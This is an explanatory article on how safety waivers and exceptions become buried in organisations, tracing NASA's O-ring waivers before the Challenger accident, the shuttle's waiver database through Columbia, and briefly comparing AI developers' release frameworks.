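# Safety waivers in organisations: how exceptions drop out of sight and who can reopen them

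## What is a safety waiver, and when is it buried?

Organisations that build spacecraft, aircraft, warships or powerful AI systems write down conditions that a product must meet before anyone uses it. Sometimes a product falls short and the people in charge decide to go ahead anyway. A safety waiver is the formal version of that decision, in which someone with the authority to do so releases a project from a particular requirement. Waivers are ordinary in engineering. NASA's rules on the subject, *Requesting Relief from Agency Mission Assurance Requirements* (2021), describe asking for relief as "both an expected and accepted part of establishing proper requirements".

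A waiver tends to cause trouble later, because it can stay in force after the facts behind it have changed and the people who signed it have left. It is buried when the people making the next decision don't know it exists, or know about it but have no way to question it. "Waiver burial" is a descriptive label, not an established term in safety engineering.

### Waivers, deviations and their neighbours

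A requirement is a safety condition that a product, test or procedure must meet under the organisation's own rules or the law. "Exception" is a general word for any departure from a requirement, approved or not. The narrower terms vary in meaning between organisations.

NASA's *Space Flight Program and Project Management Requirements* (NASA, 2024) defines waivers and deviations alike as a "documented authorization releasing a program or project from meeting a requirement". A deviation comes before the requirement is put under configuration control at the level where engineers will implement it, and a waiver comes after. Configuration control means that nobody can alter an agreed document without formal approval, so a waiver releases a project from a requirement that is already fixed. NASA reissued this procedural requirement, 7120.5F, as an interim directive in December 2024 and extended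 it to 31 January 2026 while its successor awaited approval. The agency's systems engineering rules, which run to July 2028, also distinguish waivers from deviations by the timing of the request.

Other documents use the same words differently. In the US Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-61A*, a handbook on configuration management, a deviation is written permission to depart from a requirement for a set number of units or a set period, and a contractor can ask for one even after manufacture. An older NASA slide deck, *Waiver Process*, used "waiver" for any written relief and "exception" only for permanent relief from a requirement that could not apply to the project. "I don't like it" and "I missed it" were not valid grounds for relief.

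An exemption is release from a legal requirement, and only the regulator can grant it. NASA, for example, cannot exempt itself from federal, state or local safety regulations, so its headquarters safety office reviews any request for an exemption and passes it to the agency responsible for the rule. Regulators often call exemptions waivers too. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Updates to Rulemaking and Waiver Procedures* requires anyone seeking relief from the agency's commercial space rules to cite the exact section and argue that relief would serve the public interest without endangering public safety.

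Risk acceptance is a separate decision, in which a person with authority agrees to proceed despite a known risk. A waiver usually requires this decision. At NASA, relief from a requirement takes effect only once the right officials have approved the request and accepted any increase in risk. But people also accept risks where no requirement is broken. The National Research Council, which audited NASA's safety reviews after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, reported that the agency applied the term "accepted risk" to any hazard that it could not feasibly eliminate or control. A compensating measure is a substitute safeguard that the approver requires as a condition of the exception, such as an extra inspection in place of a missing test.

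Projects can also escape a requirement without a waiver. NASA lets an official with delegated oversight rule that a requirement is "non-applicable", meaning irrelevant to the project or impossible to apply to it. Each project fills in a compliance matrix, a table in which it states its position on every requirement. An entry marked "T", for tailored, needs the approving official's signature. An entry marked "NA" needs no separate signature in the matrix, but the request and approval must still go into the project's records. This is sensible when, for example, a crew-safety rule is irrelevant to a robotic probe. Reclassification has a similar effect, because managers no longer need a waiver once they move an item into a category that the requirement does not cover.

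### Why organisations grant waivers

People write requirements in advance, often for a whole class of products, and cannot foresee every design. A requirement may be wrong for a particular case, rest on old technology, or be sound but impossible to meet before a launch date set by the positions of the planets. NASA (2025) goes further in its guidance, aiming to stop judging safety largely by compliance with prescribed requirements. Projects would instead set safety objectives and argue, with evidence, that their design meets them.

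The strongest argument for a waiver is that the alternatives are worse. Without one, people can stretch the meaning of a requirement until the product fits, ignore the requirement, or weaken it for everybody. NASA has a separate process for changing a rule permanently for all programmes, which requires a "change request" to the office that owns the rule. A waiver leaves the requirement in place and records that one project does not meet it.

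That argument is weaker when waivers become routine. The National Research Council found that NASA waived an average of two launch commit criteria, the conditions for letting a countdown proceed, per shuttle launch. It objected to a procedure that "institutionalizes" waivers and recommended that nobody have the power to waive most of these criteria.

### The life of one exception

In this invented case, which uses real procedures, a launch programme requires every fuel valve design to survive 500 openings on a test stand. The stand breaks down, and the new valve has completed only 300 openings when the rocket has to ship.

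A project seeking relief from NASA's mission assurance rules first writes a request, in which NASA asks for ten items. The project must identify the requirement, describe the departure and justify it. It must state how the risk changes for the public, the workforce, property and the environment, and separately for the crew and the mission. It must confirm that the relief breaks no law or higher policy, and say when, if ever, the product will comply. The request also lists other actions to manage the risk and includes the findings of the safety technical authority, an official whom NASA funds independently of the project. Where human safety is at stake, the people who will bear the risk, or their spokesperson, must formally agree to it. Anyone who reads the file two years later needs the gap in exact terms, such as "300 of 500 openings" rather than "valve testing incomplete".

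In the analysis, which comes next, the engineers argue that 300 openings are plenty because the valve opens only 12 times in a flight. A later reader most needs to know the assumption behind that conclusion. If the next mission opens the valve 80 times, the argument is much weaker, even though the wording of the waiver hasn't changed. For software waivers, NASA recommends that the technical authority obtain a risk assessment from the centre's safety organisation before approving anything.

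At NASA, the organisation that set the requirement decides whether to grant the waiver, unless it has formally delegated that power. Any delegation must keep those who run programmes separate from those who own the institutional rules. The agency's safety chief leaves many decisions to technical authorities at project level but keeps others, including those on nuclear flight safety and the rating of spacecraft for human crews. A team member who thinks an approval is wrong can raise a Formal Dissent, which goes to at least two levels of management above the original decision and can reach the Administrator. Management's response is then added to the project record, so a later decision-maker should be able to find out who approved the valve, by what authority, and whether anybody objected.

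The approver attaches conditions. The waiver covers one flight only, a leak check must be done on the day of launch, and the remaining 200 openings must be completed as soon as the stand works again. NASA's software handbook lists scope, duration and mitigating factors among the contents of a waiver request. Whoever decides on the next flight needs to know whether the leak check was done and whether the waiver has expired. If nobody set an end point, the waiver stays in force until somebody thinks to stop it.

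Once a waiver is approved, someone files the decision. At NASA, approved requests become part of the "retrievable" records of the programme or project, and the Ames centre has requesters submit them through the system it uses to report problems and track their correction. Being retrievable is a modest standard, because a manager can retrieve a waiver only if she already suspects it exists. In November 2024 NASA added instructions to its compliance matrix saying that where tailoring increases risk, the project should supply evidence that an official accepted the risk, and should track it. Tracking gives people a reason to look at the risk again, which an archive does not. A register, a single list of the exceptions in force, would do so more directly.

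A second mission now adopts the valve because it has flown successfully, but the waiver may not come with it. NASA also allows blanket approvals. A directorate or programme obtains relief once for a type of project, and eligible projects need not ask for it again. This saves a lot of paperwork, but it also means that a project manager can inherit a judgement from people who had never heard of her project. She needs the original reasoning and a list of how her project differs. Wrong labels can be carried over in the same way. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, most problem reports before the accident still listed a booster joint as having a redundant seal, although NASA had stopped counting on that seal in 1982.

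A review should check the old decision against new evidence, such as a leak in a similar valve on another rocket. AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document* quotes the US military's system safety standard, which requires officials to accept a known hazard's risk again if mishap reports or user feedback show that it is more or less dangerous than people thought. The National Research Council similarly said that shuttle waivers should fully reflect current data and designs. Besides the approval form, a reviewer needs the evidence that has arrived since and needs to know who can act on it.

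The exception can end in several ways. The valve may complete its 500 openings once the stand is working again, which removes the gap. The project may renew the waiver for another flight. Or the engineers may conclude that 500 was always excessive and ask the owner of the rule to change it. Tracking systems may show "closed" in all of these cases, and also when a clerk has closed the entry because the paperwork was complete. The next decision-maker has to know which of these happened, because after a renewal the valve is still untested beyond 300 openings.

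### Two tests for burial

An exception that is still in force is buried if the answer to either of these questions is no:

- Can the next decision-maker see that it exists, why someone granted it and what has changed since?
- Can anyone make it subject to decision again?

A database entry alone may not be enough for decision-makers to see a waiver, because it can omit what the approval assumed. A launch board that reads only "valve waiver, approved" learns that the exception exists, but not that the approval assumed 12 openings a flight. But the waiver need not be public. A military programme can keep it secret from the public and still show it to everyone who decides whether the aircraft flies.

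The question about reopening covers an easily overlooked case, in which everyone on the board knows about the valve and dislikes it, but under the rules the matter is settled and none of them has the standing to raise it. Their knowing about it then makes little practical difference to the flight. Reopening means that a person or body can put the exception back up for decision and has the power to change or end it, but need not end it.

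An openly accepted risk passes both tests because the people taking the next decision know about it and can revisit it. Burial is a defect in how an organisation handles a decision, so a waiver can be a serious mistake without being buried.

A concealed breach requires somebody to break a requirement and deliberately hide it from those entitled to know, whereas a waiver can be buried without anyone intending to hide it. The Rogers Commission judged that nobody had deliberately deceived the NASA official in charge of space flight about the booster joints, yet "he was obviously misled". The distinction affects the remedy, because punishing people for lying does not help when nobody lied. Normalisation of deviance, the process by which a group comes to regard a departure from its rules as normal, is one possible cause of burial, and a badly kept list is another.

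### How an AI developer decides on a release

AI companies have a rougher equivalent of the launch decision. Twelve had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A safety framework sets out which tests and safeguards a model needs before training continues or the company releases it. Most contain capability thresholds, such as the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. The developer runs evaluations, or tests of what the model can do, typically during training and before and after release, and staff compare the results with the thresholds. At OpenAI, a model that reaches the "High" threshold must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. An internal review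 body typically examines the evidence and advises, senior leaders decide whether to deploy, and the company publishes a report on the model and its tests. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment.

An exception can arise at any of these points, for example when a company releases a model before an evaluation is complete. But the developer usually controls both the requirement and the product. All twelve frameworks include provisions for revising them, so a company that cannot meet a condition may be able to rewrite it, whereas a NASA project would have to ask another office for a waiver. California's Senate Bill 53 limits this freedom somewhat by requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

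## How did the O-ring waivers go unseen before Challenger's last flight?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because a joint in its right-hand booster had failed. By then NASA had granted two separate exceptions for joints of this kind. One was a waiver that released the shuttle programme from a requirement for backup seals. The other let each flight go ahead despite a launch constraint, a formal flag on a problem serious enough to justify not launching. *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (usually known as the Rogers Commission), traces both exceptions.

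### Two rings in one joint

Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. At a joint, the rim of one case slotted into the rim of the next, and two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, closed the gap. Putty was supposed to keep the hot gas off them. When the motor lit, pressure pushed the primary ring into the gap to seal it, and the secondary ring was a backup. Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the motors, expected the pressure to close the joint more tightly, but in a 1977 test the joint opened by as much as 0.052 inches, which could leave the secondary ring with nothing to press against. That year an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center called leaving the design alone "unacceptable", but Thiokol did not think the movement would cause significant problems. Crews assembled the "field joints" between the main sections at the launch site.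 A joint of a different shape, with a better secondary seal, attached the nozzle.

### The redundancy waiver of March 1983

In 1977, NASA required most shuttle flight systems to be at least "fail-safe", meaning that the crew could still end the mission successfully after one failure. NASA graded a part Criticality 1 if its failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew, and Criticality 1R if such a part had a backup. A Criticality 1 part did not meet the fail-safe requirement, so NASA needed a waiver to fly it.

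In November 1980 NASA graded the field joint 1R, but admitted in the same entry that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal once the motor passed about 40 per cent of its maximum expected pressure. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme at the time of the accident, told investigators that he would have graded the joint 1 based on that wording. Tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers to change the grade to 1, which they did on 17 December. In the new entry, they listed the effect of a leak as loss of the mission, vehicle and crew.

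Michael Weeks, a senior official for space flight at NASA headquarters, approved the waiver on 28 March 1983. It bypassed the board that formally controlled the programme's requirements, although board representatives signed it. Aldrich and another official said that NASA had approved the waiver so that the next shuttle flight, which left a week later, could go. Weeks denied this. He said he had signed because a review committee had passed the motor in 1980, and that people in the programme thought the booster "one of the least worrisome things we had".

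Headquarters had signed the waiver, but the document did not record what the people behind it believed. Glynn Lunney, then the programme manager, testified that he had expected two working seals except where the dimensions of the parts combined badly. Marshall's booster managers thought much the same. Neither the waiver nor the critical items list included this qualification. Howard McIntosh, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the justification for flying on a single seal, told investigators that he had thought the joint "was already 1R". His justification even cited an early test as a sign that the secondary ring would stay in place. Later readers of the file would have found it hard to tell whether NASA thought it was flying with one seal or two.

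The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, in *The Silent Safety Program*, found that Marshall's tracking system still listed the joint as 1R on 7 March 1986, more than five weeks after the accident. Marshall's head of quality said that, "for some reason", his people had "kept sticking" 1R on the problem reports.

The mistake affected at least one flight decision. In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch up to then. Hot gas got past the primary ring in two field joints, and for the first time a secondary ring showed the effects of heat. Thiokol's detailed analysis warned that cold made such leaks more likely but concluded that the condition was acceptable. By the time the matter reached headquarters on 21 February, the 18 pages had been cut to a single chart, which left out the warning about cold and accepted the risk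 "because of limited exposure and redundancy". NASA had officially stopped counting on that redundancy two years earlier. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, later said such summaries were needed because headquarters reviews generally had to fit into four hours.

Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, had overall responsibility for safety at the agency. He told the Commission that if he had known in 1982 that the seal was not redundant, he would have insisted on starting a design change "right now". That claim may reflect hindsight, but he apparently did not know about the waiver, even though it was signed at headquarters.

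### The launch constraint of July 1985

Shuttle managers worked in numbered levels. Level III consisted of project offices such as Mulloy's, Level II was the programme manager's office at the Johnson Space Center in Houston, and Level I was headquarters. Before every flight, a readiness review began with the contractors and moved up through the levels to Level I.

On 25 June 1985, engineers in Utah took apart a nozzle joint from flight 51-B, which had flown in April. Hot gas had eroded the primary ring by 0.171 inches, and the ring had never sealed. The secondary ring had held but had eroded by 0.032 inches. At a review in February, engineers had expected at most 0.070 inches of erosion in the primary ring and 0.004 in the secondary. Mulloy called the erosion an event "that we certainly did not understand" and placed a launch constraint on the next flight and all later ones. Marshall's tracking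 system recorded the constraint on 10 July.

Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) questioned him about this at a closed hearing on 2 May 1986. "You put it on and you take it off", Rogers said, and Mulloy agreed. Lawrence Wear, who ran the motor project under Mulloy, brought him the case for flying each time. Wear said that he himself had never refused to waive a constraint.

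Constraints could delay a launch. Mulloy said that in 1983, after a nozzle eroded severely on one flight, he refused to accept the nozzles already fitted for the next. NASA took that shuttle back from the pad and lost about two months. Mulloy understood a constraint to mean that his office had to review the latest damage before each flight and show that it lay within past experience and test results. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, had thought a constraint was "a big deal", and she was surprised that Wear could not say how many he had waived.

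The case for this waiver rested largely on a leak check. Before launch, crews pumped gas into the space between the two rings to see whether the primary ring held. Marshall concluded that the putty had hidden a bad ring on 51-B because the check was run at only 100 pounds per square inch. At 200 pounds, the gas would blow through the putty and expose the leak. Mulloy's office also had tests in which a ring sealed after losing 0.125 inches, and a revised model that predicted the secondary ring would lose at most 0.075 inches.

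Test gas that blew through the putty also left holes in it, and hot gas could reach the rings through those holes. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with ring damage rose from 12 per cent to 56 per cent after the first increase in test pressure, and to 88 per cent at 200 pounds. The Commission wrote that "erosion was the enemy, and increased pressure was its ally". Mulloy knew that the check could make holes, but he would not blame the pressure alone, because the putty and the way crews applied it had changed too. Lowering the pressure also carried a risk, since a gentler check might pass a ring that did not seal. But all six waivers relied on the check as their compensating measure, and the possibility that it was making the damage more frequent was a good reason for someone outside his office to examine it.

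The waivers went unseen outside Marshall because Marshall did not report the launch constraint they waived. NASA's rules on problem reporting required project offices to inform Level II of any launch constraint. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, in *The Contributing Cause of the Accident*, found that Aldrich at Level II, space flight head Jesse Moore at Level I and launch director Gene Thomas knew nothing of the constraint, the reason for it or the six waivers when they reviewed Challenger's last flight. Moore had heard about the damage to 51-B at a review on 2 July, eight days before the constraint entered the tracking system, but came away believing that the higher test pressure would minimise or eliminate the erosion. The Commission also found no mention of the constraint or its waivers in the briefing papers for the later reviews. Mulloy testified that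 he was sure his office had raised the recurring damage with higher levels, but said it had never used the words "launch constraint" or "waive".

Level II had also narrowed the reporting it required. Until 1983, project offices had to send it every problem, trend and closure involving flight-critical hardware. On 7 March 1983, three weeks before Weeks signed the redundancy waiver, Level II cut this to problems with common hardware items and with the physical interfaces between parts of the shuttle. The head of safety at Johnson, who had proposed the change, later explained that the old requirements were not productive once the shuttle had gone from test flights to regular operation. Marshall still issued monthly lists of open problems through 1984 and 1985, but sent none to Level II's managers. A single copy went to Johnson, addressed to an engineer in flight control. The cut helps to explain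 why Level II missed the growing trend in O-ring damage, but Marshall still had a specific duty to report the constraint and failed to do so.

Aldrich found another gap when he looked back through the records. Every project had to log its flight anomalies and send them to Level II for formal closure, but the booster project had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly. As a result, there were no anomaly reports on the erosion to follow from one flight to the next. Much like reclassification, this put the damage in a category that Level II did not check.

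### How an unsolved problem came to be "closed"

By December 1985 Thiokol had a task force working on the joints but no repair ready. During a monthly telephone meeting, Marshall staff said that their director of engineering wanted old problems closed, especially any open for more than six months. Thiokol's Brian Russell wrote up reasons for closing the O-ring problems, and on 10 December his colleague Allan McDonald sent the request to Wear. When Rogers asked Russell why he would close a problem he was still trying to fix, Russell said that he had been asked to do it.

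The engineers had a reason for wanting to take the O-ring damage off the list of open problems. They were tracking it in three places, and Russell thought that the managers who mattered already knew about it. McDonald's letter said that the problems would not be resolved for some time. McDonald told the Commission that the list had grown so thick that people no longer paid attention to it. Meanwhile, Wear was complaining to Thiokol that it had 20 open problems and had closed only one in six months. He said he meant that Thiokol should solve its problems faster, but a contractor could easily have read the complaint as a request to shorten the list.

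Wear and Mulloy testified that they had decided to keep the O-ring problem open because they wanted the tracking system to be a second check on their own reviews. But Wear never answered McDonald's letter asking for closure, and the staff who ran the tracking system entered "contractor closure received" on 18 December and "problem is considered closed" on 23 January 1986. Both managers called the closure an error, and Mulloy pointed out that the entry lacked the project office's agreement. Rogers thought that if a single letter could close a constraint of this kind, the problem was worse than one person's mistake.

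At a readiness review, a quality representative normally pointed out the problems still open in the system. Wear said nobody did so for this problem before Challenger's last flight because the system showed it as closed. But the Level I review took place on 15 January, eight days before the entry that called the problem closed, so that entry could have affected only the final checks before launch. The December entry is the likelier explanation, and Commission staff noted that the tracking record gave 18 December as the date of the constraint's closure. Mulloy said he had regarded the constraint as still in force and had waived it for Challenger too, which would mean there was a seventh waiver that nobody recorded.

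### Would it have made a difference to see them?

The launch constraint arose from a nozzle joint, but the joint that failed on Challenger was a field joint, so the loss cannot simply be blamed on a buried waiver. Marshall tracked field-joint damage in a separate record, opened in February 1984, which listed the launch constraint as "none". Under Marshall's 1980 guidelines, any open problem with a Criticality 1 part was a constraint unless there was good reason to conclude that it would not happen on the flight in question. Yet in a March 1984 entry, Marshall accepted that erosion might happen again but declared it no constraint, because a ring would lose at most 0.090 inches and had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches missing. On a plain reading of the guidelines, the field joint should have had its own constraint.

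The damage to the nozzle joint was also a warning about the field joint. Ride argued to Mulloy that if the prediction for one had failed, he should have suspected the prediction for the other. Mulloy answered that the prediction applied only to rings that sealed, and that the nozzle ring never had. The Commission calculated that if erosion in a field joint exceeded its forecast by the same ratio, the ring would lose 0.225 inches. Roger Boisjoly, a seal engineer at Thiokol, had made the connection in July 1985. He wrote to his vice president that if the same thing happened in a field joint, whether the joint held would be a "jump ball", and people could die.

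Headquarters also knew a good deal about the O-ring problem. On 19 August 1985 managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed officials there on every case of erosion so far. In their charts, they described the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint as "most critical". They also advised that it was safe to keep flying if the joints passed the 200-pound leak check, were clean and squeezed their rings tightly enough. The Commission concluded that the briefing was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight, but officials accepted the managers' assurance and the flights continued. Aldrich's office was not involved in the briefing, and McDonald, who took part, conceded that the effect of cold on the rings may have got lost.

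The managers closest to the decision did not think the paperwork would have changed their minds either. Mulloy said he would have acted the same way without the mistaken closure. Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president who signed the recommendation to launch, had not known that the constraint required a formal waiver, and doubted that knowing would have made any difference.

The strongest argument for making the waivers visible concerns managers higher up. On the evening of 27 January, with a forecast of about 26°F (−3°C) for the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying with the O-rings below 53°F. Marshall's managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's management reversed it. Mulloy spoke to Aldrich that night about the weather at sea, where ships were waiting to recover the boosters, but did not mention the argument over the O-rings. He told the Commission that it was "clearly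 a Level III issue" and that, in his judgement, it required no waiver. If Aldrich had already known of a constraint on the O-rings and six consecutive waivers, Mulloy would have found it harder to treat a protest about them as a matter for his own office.

Thomas, the launch director, testified that with the engineers' information he would not have launched below 53 degrees. The Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the launch would have gone ahead if the decision-makers had known all the facts. Both judgements came after the accident, and both depend on the warning about temperature, which was in neither the redundancy waiver nor the constraint. Thomas could have learned from a perfectly kept register that the O-rings were a recurring problem, but not that they were dangerous in the cold. Making the waivers more visible would mainly have brought in other people to judge Mulloy's case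 for flying, including the leak check it depended on.

The Commission put much of the blame on Marshall, where it saw a tendency to contain serious problems and resolve them internally. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the records and testimony, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules. Those rules prescribed a waiver for a Criticality 1 part, and the shuttle had many of them, but to outsiders "waived" sounded as if someone had disregarded a safety rule. In her view, the engineers and managers gradually came to accept the O-ring damage as flights kept returning safely, and they sincerely believed the risk was acceptable.

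Her account fits the redundancy waiver well, because NASA's managers formally approved it and most of them trusted the joint. It fits the launch constraint less well, because Marshall was clearly required to report the constraint to Level II and did not. But if she is right about what the managers believed, Marshall might well have given Aldrich the same assurance that headquarters had accepted in August, even if it had reported the constraint.

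## What happened when the Space Shuttle had thousands of waivers?

Before Challenger's last flight, senior managers did not know about the O-ring waivers because the people who knew had not reported them. After the accident, NASA formally reviewed every critical part of the shuttle again, and it soon had thousands of waivers on file. Staff could look them up, but three reviews over the next 15 years found that the people who decided whether to launch still lacked a clear picture of the risks they were accepting.

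### How NASA decided on waivers

NASA graded a part Criticality 1 or 1R if its failure could destroy the shuttle. Each of these parts went on the Critical Items List with a "retention rationale", a written case for flying it anyway. Managers relied mainly on this document when granting waivers. According to the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), their decisions were subjective and followed no consistent criteria. In the meetings the council's committee audited, managers discussed each item at length, and the waiver apparently passed if nobody was assigned a follow-up task.

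The engineers responsible for a design usually wrote the case for keeping it. They tended to list successful tests and leave out awkward evidence. The case for the booster joint, for example, never included the O-ring damage found after December 1982. New rules after the accident required engineers to revise the case whenever a part or its testing changed, but some staff the committee interviewed had not heard of the requirement, and many regarded the revisions as bookkeeping. NASA's managers replied that the engineers carried the burden of proof and that their judgement was the real basis for each decision. The committee agreed that judgement was crucial, but thought it too open to outside pressure and gaps in knowledge to be the only basis.

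Meanwhile, the list grew from 2,369 Criticality 1 and 1R items at the time of the Challenger accident to 4,686 by November 1987. Much of the increase came from new counting rules, under which engineers listed components individually even when several were identical. In the main engine's turbomachinery, the count rose from 8 to 67. The committee worried that outsiders would wrongly conclude that the shuttle had become twice as dangerous.

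NASA's managers argued that all these items deserved equal attention because any of them could be catastrophic. The committee thought equal attention could harm safety, since it left senior people less time for the failures most likely to happen. Before the Challenger accident, the orbiter had suffered 56 Criticality 1 failures in flight, none of which led to the worst-case result. NASA developed a ranking method and told each project to name its 20 riskiest items, but the committee doubted that the exercise would affect the next launch.

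The process that produced the waivers was having little influence on what NASA fixed. When the committee looked at where the repairs were coming from, NASA had ordered 159 changes that had to be complete before the shuttle flew again. The critical items process or the related hazard analyses had prompted only one of the 23 changes to the main engine and four of the 48 to the orbiter. Most of the rest addressed old concerns that engineers had from flight experience and analysis.

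### Why launch managers did not see them

During the launch of the shuttle Columbia in July 1999 (flight STS-93), a gold-coated pin about an inch long shot out of an engine's injector and ruptured three of the nozzle's 1,080 cooling tubes. Fuel leaked and the engines shut down 0.15 seconds early, but the shuttle still reached orbit. NASA then asked a team of experts from NASA, the military and industry to examine the shuttle programme. The team's report, *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team* (2000), contains the clearest explanation of how a waiver on file could go unseen.

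More than 500 waivers applied to STS-93, many of them dating from 1988. The team found that NASA rarely re-examined or removed waivers. Nobody briefed managers on existing waivers at the Flight Readiness Review, because a board had already approved them. The team thought this procedure "makes the risks accepted for launch invisible" to the managers. In a newspaper article, *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (2005), John Kelly later attributed the invisibility to both the number of waivers and the way NASA approved them. The number also alarmed the team, but in the passage quoted here it blamed only the procedure. If the procedure is at fault, shortening the list is not enough, because managers still won't see the remaining waivers unless someone briefs them.

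The procedure made some sense, because a board had already considered each waiver, and reviewing 500 of them at even a minute each would take more than eight hours. The team wanted the programme to review every waiver before every flight, but it did not want top managers to search through "reams of data" themselves. When the team asked programme staff how they checked the critical waivers, the staff said that they made no summary charts and that the details were in the database.

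The team searched the database for any approved waiver for flying an engine with a newly fitted pin and no test firing. Two of the programme's experts helped, but a search for "hot-fire" failed and the software could not handle more refined searches. The waivers and deviations for STS-93 ran to 350 pages, and the team noted none that concerned the pins or the missing test.

Engineers used these pins to close off worn parts of the injector. They had fitted 212 over the years, and 19 had come out in ground tests, all but one of them at the first firing, so there was good reason to fire an engine on the ground after fitting a pin. Yet NASA had skipped this test before six earlier flights, and the pins had stayed in. Engineers classed the work as a "standard repair", so it did not go to senior managers for a decision. The problem-reporting system contained only three of the ten known occasions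 on which pins had come out. The 350 pages covered hundreds of accepted departures from the rules, but not the one that damaged the engine.

### What each count measured

Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank had struck its left wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the Critical Items List by then tracked 5,396 hazards, of which 4,222 were in Criticality 1 or 1R. Of those, 3,233 (about 77 per cent) had waivers. NASA had left more than 36 per cent of these waivers, at least 1,160, unreviewed for ten years.

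The board found that only the most expert users could work effectively with the waiver section of the database, three years after the assessment team had told NASA to modernise it. Reading all 3,233 waivers at five minutes each would have taken about 270 hours.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also took the growing number of critical items and waivers as a sign that risk had grown. This inference is weak because a change in counting rules had helped to double the number of critical items in 1987 without any change to the shuttle. The share of unreviewed waivers is better evidence of a problem. Over ten years of flights, new data had accumulated and the hardware had aged, but nobody had checked whether the original reasoning for these waivers still held.

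Press reports gave other totals. Kelly's newspaper, Florida Today, had counted 1,672 waivers in the summer after the accident, and his 2005 article gave a figure of nearly 6,000. The main figures measure different things:

| Figure | Source | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2,369 | National Research Council | Criticality 1 and 1R items at the time of the Challenger accident |
| 4,686 | National Research Council | The same classes in November 1987, under new counting rules |
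| More than 500 | NASA's assessment team | Waivers that applied to one flight in 1999 |
| 3,233 | Columbia Accident Investigation Board | Criticality 1 and 1R items with waivers in 2003 |
| 1,672 | Kelly | Waivers on critical systems when Columbia launched |
| Nearly 6,000 | Kelly | Waivers of any shuttle engineering or safety requirement |

The largest figure covers the whole programme, including minor requirements. The figure of 1,672 is harder to reconcile with the board's 3,233, because both concern parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Kelly wrote that 1,672 was twice the number at the time of Challenger, which would make the earlier figure about 840, far below the 2,369 critical items of that period. The newspaper therefore probably counted a narrower class, such as parts without a backup, or documents that each covered several parts.

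### How small risks add up

Suppose that 3,000 exceptions each add a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing the shuttle on a given flight. The 1 in 100,000 figure is illustrative, not a NASA estimate. If the failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't change the likelihood of another, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.99999 to the power of 3,000, or about 97 per cent, so the exceptions together add about a 3 per cent chance of loss. A board that takes requests one at a time never has to approve that combined risk, because each request adds only 1 in 100,000.

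If the failures are not independent, the total risk can be lower or higher. A single cause, such as an unusually rough launch, might set off many failures at once. The failures would then be concentrated in fewer flights, so the chance of losing any particular flight would fall. If all 3,000 failures always occurred together, that chance would be only 1 in 100,000. The total cannot exceed 3 per cent as long as the individual figures are right and cover every way the exceptions can cause a loss.

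But the risk figure for a single exception often assumes that something else will work. Suppose an engineer defends an exception by arguing that a part and its backup each fail once in 1,000 flights, so both should fail together only once in a million. If one in ten failures of the main part also disables the backup, both will fail once in 10,000 flights, 100 times as often. The orbiter had weaknesses of this kind. NASA's assessment team noted 76 places where the design compromised the redundancy of the wiring, and in six of them damage in a single area would shut down all three main engines.

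Exceptions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. 3,000 exceptions form about 4.5 million pairs, and if each pair added a risk of just 1 in 100 million, together they would add a risk of roughly 4.5 per cent. NASA was badly placed to find such combinations. The National Research Council had complained in 1988 that NASA's analyses concentrated on single failures, and from 2001 the shuttle programme no longer required Boeing, which did its hazard analysis, to consider the shuttle as a whole.

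A shared bias in the estimates would also change the result. If the engineers' written cases leaned towards "safe", as the council thought, and every estimate was ten times too low, the true figure would be about 26 per cent rather than 3 per cent.

Real risks are also spread far less evenly than in this example. The National Research Council noted that analysts of a modern nuclear plant typically identify several million sequences of events that could melt the core, but five to ten account for 90 per cent of the risk. If ten of the 3,000 exceptions carried 90 per cent of the 3 per cent risk, each of those ten would have about a 1 in 370 chance of destroying the shuttle. Fixing the other 2,990 would remove only a tenth of the risk.

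### The clear-out of 2003 to 2005

While the shuttles were grounded after the Columbia accident, the programme spent two years reviewing every known departure from its requirements. Kelly reported that the programme cut the number of waivers from nearly 6,000 to about 500. A programme statement on SpaceRef gave similar figures, from over 5,000 to under 500. *Backstop*, a 2005 article, put the number on the shuttle Discovery at about 300 shortly before its return to flight. In its final account of the recovery, NASA (2007) listed the waiver review among the programme's own "raising the bar" actions, separately from its responses to the accident investigation board's recommendations.

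The reviewers found thousands of waivers for parts that no longer flew, equipment that engineers had since redesigned, and procedures that no longer suited the shuttle's missions. Others were duplicates, and a single type of problem could produce hundreds of waivers. Wayne Hale, the programme's deputy manager, said in *Independent Safety Group Tackles Launch Waivers for Discovery's Flight* that the huge number had "clogged the system" and kept managers from picking out the safety concerns. He expected the shorter list to keep their attention on real problems.

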